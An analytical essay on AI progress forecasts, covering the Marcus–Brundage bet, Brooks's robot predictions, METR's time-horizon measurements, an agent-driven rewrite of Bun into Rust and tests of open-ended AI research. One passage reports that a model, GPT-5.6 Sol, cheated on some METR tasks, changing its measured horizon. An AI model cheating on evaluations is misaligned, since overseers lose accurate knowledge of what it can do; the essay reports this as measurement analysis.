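Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024), he and Marcus agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They kept four of the tasks offered to Musk and dropped the kitchen task, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Brundage staked $20,000 and Marcus $2,000. Both will give their money to charity whatever happens, and the result decides only who picks the charities.

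At those stakes, Brundage should expect to gain only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave him a 17% chance in January 2025 (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*) and 14.5% that October (*Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*). Yet in January 2025 they also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030, which was the original condition for Musk to win.

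The table gives the main obstacle to each task in the two wagers. "Ability" means that no system has shown it can do the task, "reliability" means that systems can do it but make too many mistakes, and "judge" means that the terms are too vague to tell whether a system has passed.

| Task | Wager | Main obstacle | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an unseen film and know when to laugh | Both | Judge | Models can answer questions about video, but the terms set no number of films and no pass mark |
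| Answer questions about a new novel | Both | Reliability | A whole novel fits in a context window; wrong answers remain possible |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Both | Reliability | Agents write programs of this length, but passing tests does not prove that a program has no bugs |
| Formalize proofs from the literature | Both | Reliability | Models write long proofs in Lean, but these do not always match the paper |
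| Cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Musk | Ability | No robot has shown that it can do a cook's work in unfamiliar kitchens |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality | Brundage | Reliability | Models write fluently, but obvious inventions would fail the task |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Brundage | Ability | GPT-6 Astra does well on ARC-AGI-3's small unfamiliar games, which are far simpler than most commercial ones |
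| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Brundage | Reliability | Software can look up every case cited, but a model may still misdescribe one |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Brundage | Ability | thezvi still called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing in November |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Brundage | Ability | No model has a screenplay of this standard to its name |
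| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Brundage | Judge | The terms do not say how much human direction is too much |

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, published in January 2025, Marcus predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks that year, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. That December he reported that no system had solved more than four, "or maybe any", and on 2 September 2026 he put the number at "approximately zero". Marcus is a party to the bet, and these counts are his own rather than the judges'. The latest also came before that autumn's mathematical results. Zero is defensible if a single lapse counts as failure, but a lenient panel might already accept five or six of the tasks, since most are no longer entirely beyond the systems' abilities.

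Brundage wins only if AI masters at least eight of the ten tasks, so it must complete at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks with little or no human involvement. A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's announcement objected that these three go beyond general intelligence, because hardly any people can do them, while another thought the books and screenplays might be feasible. Because so few people can do these tasks, a score of seven would hardly be evidence against general intelligence, though Marcus and Brundage agree that eight would be strong evidence for it.

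The discovery task may be Brundage's best chance. The Riemann proof is surely important enough, but a mathematician steered the work, and the judges would also have to accept mathematics as science. *hurtling through 2026*, a mid-2026 check of dated forecasts, offers weaker evidence on long creative writing. It considers whether a model could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as the well-regarded *Counterfeit Monkey*, or into an equally ambitious visual novel. Two AI models, Sol and Fable, judged that this was clearly not yet possible. They were judging systems much like themselves, so their opinion counts for less than that of a panel of human players.

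The terms also let the judges credit a task that nobody has attempted, provided it would be feasible at modest cost. Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. This protects Brundage if no company sees a reason to build an obituary writer, but it means the judges may have to decide the bet on an estimate instead of a demonstration.

### Twenty proofs out of twenty

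Marcus's 2022 formalization task requires a system to formalize "arbitrary proofs" from the mathematical literature. Under a literal reading, a system could fail on a single paper but could never pass, however many it formalized. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the challenge after the bet with Brundage. He and Ernest Davis, who had originally framed the challenge, worked out a softer version in which the system would have to formalize all of twenty papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers could rely only on theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or on ones that could be reached with a limited amount of further reading.

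That replaces "arbitrary" with a specific but demanding number. If a system succeeds on each paper with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing is p²⁰. At p = 0.95 this is about 36%, so a system that formalizes nineteen papers in twenty on average would usually fail. An even chance of passing requires p of about 0.966. A perfect score would still leave p uncertain, as twenty straight failures would. After a perfect score, p could still be as low as 0.86.

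Some of the terms for the twenty papers are still unsettled. Marcus and Brundage have not fixed the amount of extra reading, which their footnote gives as "N [TBA]" pages. Their suggested budget is per task, and if all twenty papers count as one task, each gets $50,000 of computing and half a person-week. The terms don't specify what the people helping may do. Setting up the software would be harmless, but repairing the hard step of a proof would be doing part of the test. *Nature* describes a similar problem in the February 2026 trial round of First Proof, a test built from unpublished research questions. Anyone could enter a system, the organizers did not officially verify the results, and nobody could independently check whether people had helped.

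A computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but not that it matches the proof in the paper. A reader of Marcus's letter to Musk asked whether a different, valid proof would count if the original text could fairly describe it. Published proofs skip steps, so any translator has to supply some of the argument, and there is no clear point at which filling a gap becomes finding a new proof.

Translating a proof into Lean can also change the theorem. OpenAI's Lean proofs on the exponential time hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem both differ from the papers published with them. In the first case, the Lean version would pass if the judge required only the main conclusion, but not if the judge required the paper's exact theorem. Both proofs are impressive mathematics, but it is doubtful that they count as translations of the papers. The Riemann proof doesn't help settle the question,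 because Alpöge and Claude were producing a new proof, not formalizing one from the literature. A convincing pass would require outsiders to choose the papers, compare each formal theorem with the original and publish every failure. Without such a test, the proof task is undecided under the softer terms, and Marcus's literal claim of 2022 still stands.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them every year until 2050 (Brooks, 2018). He made them without an opponent or a stake. Most say that an event will happen "no earlier than" (NET) a given year, and some also give a year by which he expects it. His forecasts about AI and robots, apart from those about the press and investors, are below. The grades come from *Predictions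 Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and his update that summer, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Latest grade or state |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, by 2027 | Brooks counts it as correct: language models in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context and no repetitive patterns | Lab demo NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic |
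| A robot that carries a package from a van to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | No plausible demo; he has called the 2028 date early, as correct |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Called early, as correct |
| A robot that gets around almost any US home | Lab demo NET 2026, products NET 2030 and 2035 | No demo by summer 2026; products open |
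| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, by 2040 | Open |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or people's, as a six-year-old understands people | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks was too generous to himself when he counted language models as the "next big thing" after deep learning. They are deep neural networks, and he describes them that way in the January scorecard, so the prediction as worded is still open, with a year to go. He was stricter about his prediction on conversational agents. ChatGPT can talk without falling into recognizable patterns, but Brooks withheld the point because it lacked a lasting memory that it could update.

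Brooks's record on robots is strong, but a "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the machine arrives early, so he will have been right even if no robot ever helps an old person out of bed. He says he expected more progress, and he now doubts that anyone will deploy the delivery robot this decade. His forecasts do conflict with what some companies have promised. In January he cited the head of a humanoid-robot company who expected its machines to be in 10% of US households by 2030. A safe robot that could manage the stairs and clutter of ordinary American homes would prove Brooks wrong if it went on sale before 2030.

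In 2025 he added five forecasts for the decade to 2036, which will be harder to grade. One is that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. Another is that companies will surround language models with mechanisms to constrain them. He doesn't say how to measure either.

### Marcus's forecasts for 2026

By his own scoring, Marcus got sixteen out of seventeen on his high-confidence predictions for 2025, though some were safe, such as that AGI would not arrive that year. He expected to do worse in 2026 because he thought the field had become more open to new ideas.

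Marcus's first prediction for 2026 was again that AGI would not arrive that year or in 2027. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had already been achieved, though his example was an agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the field was 70 to 80% of the way there. An essay in *Nature* argued that AGI was here. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, replied that high benchmark scores are not the flexible competence the term originally meant. Marcus's prediction has held so far under his own definition, which requires reliability comparable to a person's, but under Huang's it had failed by spring.

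Marcus also predicted that humanoid robots for the home would be "all demo and very little product". This is consistent with what Brooks told him in September, that no deployed humanoid was anywhere near 1% as productive as a human. The evidence so far also supports his forecast of a growing public backlash. Marcus expected AI to become an issue in the midterm elections, and the November votes against data centres suggest that it did. He added that Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI, a forecast that can't yet be judged wrong because it has no deadline.

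Two other predictions are too vague to score. Marcus predicted that work on neurosymbolic methods and world models (representations of how an environment behaves) would escalate, but he did not say how to measure this. He also predicted that people would come to see 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, but he allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, so a rise in 2026 does not count against him. He did not say how long such a rise could last.

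## Week-long tasks whose result can be checked

One common claim is that agents fail at long tasks because they forget the goal, repeat a step that has already failed or build on an early mistake until nothing works. This was a fair description in 2023, when the best models usually failed at tasks that take a programmer more than a few minutes. By METR's measurements, the best agents of late 2026 succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person a working week, provided that a computer can check the result.

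LeCun argued that language models should fail at long tasks. Suppose each token has a small probability ε of taking the answer off course. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. If ε is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer stays on course 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never does. In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun said that fixing this would require a major redesign of the models.

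The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that mistakes are permanent. An agent that runs its program, reads the error message and corrects the faulty line can finish a long task if it fixes errors faster than it makes them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, attribute much of the progress to this ability to adapt to mistakes. They sorted failed attempts by cause and found that a GPT-4 model from late 2023 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 cases, while o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did so in 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4.

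### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and West's team at METR proposed measuring agents by their time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. The original suite had 170 tasks, nearly all involving software. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes people three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a trading program to run about thirty times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours. The longest tasks take around 30 hours.

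METR then paid skilled people to do the tasks and timed them. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on about 800 attempts. The length of a task is the average time taken by the people who succeeded. Agents attempt the same tasks, and a program scores the results.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

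Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is ½, so h is called the 50% horizon. A computer fits h and β to the results.

Suppose a model passes 77% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 23% of those that take four hours. The two rates are equally far from 50%, so the horizon lies halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so the horizon is two doublings, or one hour. β is about 0.6, and the curve predicts that the model will pass about 8% of 16-hour tasks.

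A one-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent runs for an hour, since it may finish much sooner. A model with that horizon fails half of one-hour jobs, so nobody can rely on it for them. The 80% horizons that Kwa and West's team measured were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons.

### From four minutes to a working week

The original study found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's later estimates for several of the models below. The value for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder), and the value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

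| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Roughly 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

These figures don't all come from the same tasks, because METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. But Mythos Preview was already at the upper limit of what this suite could measure, so METR needed harder tasks.

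Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the result on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with a new suite called TH2. According to MIT Technology Review's account, as relayed in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. The lengths of these long tasks are estimates. Timing people on them would be very expensive, since one attempt at a week-long task costs a week of an expert's pay and may fail.

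The value for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the technology news site The Information. The same report says the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. "About a work week" is a rounded, second-hand figure, so it is safer to read it as tens of hours than as exactly forty.

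The rise from 12 hours in February to 40 in September does fit the earlier trend. It would mean one doubling about every four months, though the two values come from different suites. If a doubling time of 3.6 months held, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in spring 2027. The 2025 paper projected that for between late 2028 and early 2031. METR's figure also does not reflect the newest models. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra three days before the update. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments.

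### How far to trust the figures

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and others that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results gave little evidence of where its abilities ended. METR's confidence interval for the model's 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR warned people to take this noise seriously. Longer tasks help, but only if the human completion times assigned to them are about right.

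The human times are uncertain. On the longer tasks in the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR left out the failures when it calculated task lengths. Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts lengthens the task estimates, which raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR timed unusually fast or slow people throughout, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

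The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the horizons all shift by that factor and their growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would distort that rate. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

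How long a job takes also depends on how well a person knows the code. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers on a small set of METR's own programming jobs. METR's horizons compare agents with skilled people who are new to the project. A job that takes such a person a 40-hour week might take a company's own staff, who maintain the code, between two and eight hours.

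A more basic objection is that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. Marcus made it in *The latest AI scaling graph*, though he praised the care METR had put into its tasks. One of the tasks is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies. It takes experts 23 hours and 37 minutes on average, and its instructions are 3,000 words long. Work like this may take people days because it has many tedious details, but that does not necessarily make it equally hard for a model.

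In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) checked the premise on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Marcus's objection is a good one for part of the early trend but weaker for the growth since 2025.

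In June 2026 METR gave three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model passes four of ten attempts without cheating, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the testers discard those attempts. If the odds of success changed by that same factor at every task length, the highest horizon would be more than four times the lowest on a curve with β at 0.6. Counting cheating as failure is the right choice for judging whether a model did the work, but it may underrate a model that could also have succeeded without cheating.

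These errors are too small to make the original claim correct. Task length rose from 4 minutes to 40 hours, a 600-fold increase. Even if the latest value were ten times too high, agents would still be completing tasks 60 times as long as in 2023.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

One project from 2026, translating the program Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, was far larger than a week's work. Bun runs software written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner started it in 2021 in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves once the program no longer needs it. Code that releases memory too early, twice or never causes crashes and leaks, and Sumner was tired of fixing such bugs one at a time. Rust's compiler rejects many of them before the program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he estimated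 that a small team would need a full year to translate them.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents completed the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is the company's account of its own model.

Sumner made the main decisions before the agents wrote any code. He chose to translate everything at once and to keep the structure of the old program, so each new file would closely match an old one. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Other agents checked their proposals, and Sumner read through the results. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on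 all 1,448.

The full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the code, and some used commands that set aside or discarded the others' unsaved changes. Sumner had Claude forbid those commands in the instructions, then split the work among four copies with 16 agents each. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says the translation took about two days and none of it compiled at first. The agents spent about 12 hours fixing around 1,600 compiler errors. They then got Bun's individual commands to run and worked through its tests.

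They did all this in about 50 workflows, which are loops of writing and checking. One agent wrote a change, and at least two others looked for reasons it would fail. The reviewers had separate context windows and saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning. In one case, the new code handed a piece of memory to a library that would release it a moment later, but Rust would have released it immediately, so the same memory would have been released twice. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the bug before it became part of the program.

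Bun's existing tests made the project possible. They contained about a million separate checks and were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run on both versions. The old program also showed what the new one should do in nearly every case. Few software projects start with such a complete description of the goal.

The port could also be divided into thousands of short tasks. The average file had about 370 lines, and an agent could translate one without considering the whole program. The port therefore doesn't show that a single agent can complete a task that would take a person a year. Sumner also did much of the coordination. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output, and when he found a problem, he had Claude change the workflow that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

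Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found Bun 1.4.0, a version newer than any full public release at the time, in his own copy of Claude Code. That supports Sumner's claim that the port is in daily use, though it doesn't rule out new bugs. The port also doesn't yet provide all the promised safety, because it stays close to the old Zig code and in places uses Rust's "unsafe" mode, which permits operations that the compiler cannot check. Sumner plans to reduce its use gradually.

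*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes an earlier project in which 16 agents wrote a compiler from scratch. It had about 100,000 lines and cost just under $20,000. The agents made good progress while there were many separate tests to fix. But when they had to compile Linux, a very large program, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. As in the Bun port, a person had to split one long task into many shorter ones. Carlini had an existing compiler handle most of Linux's files, which let each agent look for faults in a different part, and the agents began making progress again.

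### What is left of the claim

The claim that agents lose track of what they are doing on long work no longer holds for self-contained, checkable tasks of up to about a working week, if success half the time is enough. LeCun's argument has also failed as a general rule, since today's agents still write one token at a time yet finish work that takes far more tokens than his formula would allow.

But METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions, mistakes seldom have serious consequences, and the agent doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. Witkin concludes that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. They do show that agents can keep a long piece of work on track, which many people doubted. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Among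 tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they were improving at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

Even a task with a perfectly checkable result can be hard if it requires a new idea. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model in the shortest time. Since 2024 they have cut that time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models a recent record to improve, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR very roughly estimates that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement, so with $10,000 they would gain about 4%. Those models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so this result may be out of date.

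Agents also do less well outside such tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 35% of its own research tasks of four to eight hours. Naam argues from data of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, and METR found in its own update that models were weaker than people at work that calls for judgement. For checkable work, the remaining doubt is whether agents can manage without supervision and full context. An agent would remove that doubt if it took over unfamiliar projects with incomplete instructions and finished month-long jobs in them more than half the time, without anyone dividing up the work or fixing the process along the way.

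## Open-ended projects of a week or more without supervision

Much paid work can't be checked automatically. A manager might ask why customers are leaving and what the company should do about it. No program can score the answer, and part of the job is deciding which question is worth answering. One claimed limit on such work still holds: nobody has shown a system that can take a loosely specified project of a week or more from brief to accepted result, without human correction, at a useful rate.

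### What the claim covers

The verdict depends on the definitions of four terms. A "week" means 40 hours of work for a skilled person who is new to the project, which is how METR measures tasks. "Open-ended" means that the goal is partly undefined and that assessing the result takes judgement. "Without human correction" means that the client may answer the agent's questions about what is wanted, but nobody reads drafts, points out mistakes or picks the best of several attempts. A "useful rate" means that clients accept at least half of the results as delivered. This threshold is lenient, since few employers would keep a contractor if they had to reject half the work.

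Changing any one of these terms can change the verdict.

| Change to the claim | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standing | No system has a public record of meeting all four conditions |
| A program can check the result | Overturned | GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time on METR's week-long tasks |
| A person may correct the agent | Undecided | Agents translated Bun under supervision, but its tests largely defined the goal, and one project gives no success rate |
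| The work takes a person about two hours | Undecided | OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time, but only by the company's own estimate |
| The week is the agent's own running time | Undecided | Anthropic has reported a run of more than 30 hours, but a single run gives no success rate |

The closest thing to a counterexample is a 30-hour run by Claude. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez recalls Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that Claude had built an app resembling Slack, the office chat program, without human intervention. But running time is a poor measure of a project, because a slower agent would score higher. Claude also had an existing product to imitate, which answered most of the questions that a vague brief leaves open.

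### Judging evaluations and arguments

An agent working alone for a week has to judge its own ideas and drafts. This judgment is hard to train with reinforcement learning, because it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good.

METR tested judgement directly in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models graded arguments worse than people did. It gives no numbers for either task.

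According to the same summary, however, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Some accounts therefore make the designs sound useless and others nearly good enough. Both can be right if the bar is a minimum standard of quality and "useful" means that METR would run the evaluation. A competent design can still measure something METR already measures or doesn't need to know.

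On that reading, the models have improved quickly but have not yet produced a design that the client wanted. Evaluation design also favours them, because METR's researchers could read each proposal and judge it immediately. Results on such tasks will probably stay rough, because experts have to grade every attempt and can disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

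### Whole research projects

Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing the full claim in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The work was unpublished, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome.

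The original authors knew the questions better than any outside reviewer, which made them well placed to judge, but they may have favoured their own way of answering them. A fairer comparison would mix the agents' papers with papers by people given the same brief, and hide from the judges which were which. The sample is also very small. After two failures in two independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. The study is therefore better evidence of where agents fail than of how often. The agents could build and run the experiments, but they did not turn them into research that specialists would accept.

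*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) removed the need for a human judge. It packaged the data, scoring program and older methods from each of five papers that had won distinctions at conferences in 2025. It left out each paper's new method, and the agent had to invent something that beat the older ones. Putting the missing method back reproduced the published scores with only small deviations, which confirmed that each task was solvable.

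An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It beat the older methods in one of the 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Its results stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that it was impatient, managed its time badly, was overconfident in weak hypotheses and struggled to run experiments in parallel. But its one success also beat the published solution to a task from a prize-winning paper, so the agent could do original research of this kind, though very rarely.

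GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the two other systems in the study, built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are also out of date, so the success rate no longer describes current systems. The kinds of failure are more informative, because the agents made poor judgements, such as when to give up on an idea, even though a program scored their work. People find that hard as well. The Decoder reports that contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model faster, told METR they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

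### Freelance projects

Research is an unusually demanding test, and most week-long projects don't require a discovery. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tests agents on 240 ordinary paid projects that freelancers had already completed, including product videos, architectural plans, data dashboards and small games. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, though half of the projects took under 12. An agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's.

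The best agent at launch, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, about six. Many deliveries were incomplete, some files would not open, and other work looked amateurish. The agents tested are now more than a year old, so the score is a starting point for comparison but weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

Even a current score would need careful interpretation, because many of the projects depend on seeing and hearing. An agent that cannot see that a chair it drew has three legs will fail however well it plans. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work, partly because of poor perception. The index is therefore good evidence about whether agents can replace freelancers, but weaker evidence about whether they can handle a loose brief. A separate score for projects that are mainly text, data or code would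 help to distinguish these two abilities.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

The most detailed figures on how well agents do real work come from OpenAI, which released them in September and updated them in November. OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

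The figures stop at eight hours, but they allow a rough guess about longer work. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two ranges are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through success rates of 46% and 35% at those midpoints, crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and falls to about 13% at 40 hours. That is a long extrapolation from two points, so 13% could easily be wrong. But the success rate at 40 hours would still be below 35% unless it stopped falling as tasks got longer.

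The success rate also varies widely with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A lack of judgement is unlikely to explain every failure in the last group, since a computer can test much of that code. Agents may also fail because they don't know the company's software and habits the way its staff do, which is more a problem of memory and learning than of open-endedness.

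Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports from the September figures that people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) describes these as tasks that took the *agents* four to eight hours, while Help Net Security takes the hours to be the time a person would need. The second reading is more likely, because OpenAI measures tasks that way in its November update. It would be wrong to combine this share with the October success rates, because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports and in November described agents as completing tasks "on their own".

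### Do benchmarks overstate real work?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, thinks these figures discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, which published similar data when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI estimate already includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible.

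Naam compares these lengths with predictions based on benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one number, and among the models METR measured, each extra five points went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. If that pattern held for newer models, their horizons would be 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google, which works out to about nine hours and six hours. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the charts imply.

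Witkin's explanation is that a benchmark needs tasks a computer can score, so it leaves out the messier ones. METR's staff had already listed much the same differences, and Witkin emphasizes their finding in the original study that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. The tasks also aren't a random sample of anyone's work, since METR says it mostly builds ones that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two.

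One reply is that Naam's multiples of 33 and 41 compare real-world results with a prediction, not a measurement. By his description, the highest 80% horizon on METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Much or all of this gap could come from whose time METR counts. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers on the same jobs, whereas OpenAI's research tasks belong to people who know the code. Naam acknowledges that an expert may be up to ten times as fast, but thinks this is too little to explain his gaps.

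Defenders of METR's charts should be careful with this reply, because it implies that agents that finish week-long METR tasks still can't replace a week of an employee's time at a useful rate, even where a program can check the result.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of 80%. In March, a curve through OpenAI's two success rates would have crossed 50% at about 50 minutes. By October that point had moved to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% point on the same curves hardly moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. These 80% values are uncertain because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the two ranges, but they fit Naam's finding. Agents now complete many more of the long tasks but still fail too often on the short ones.

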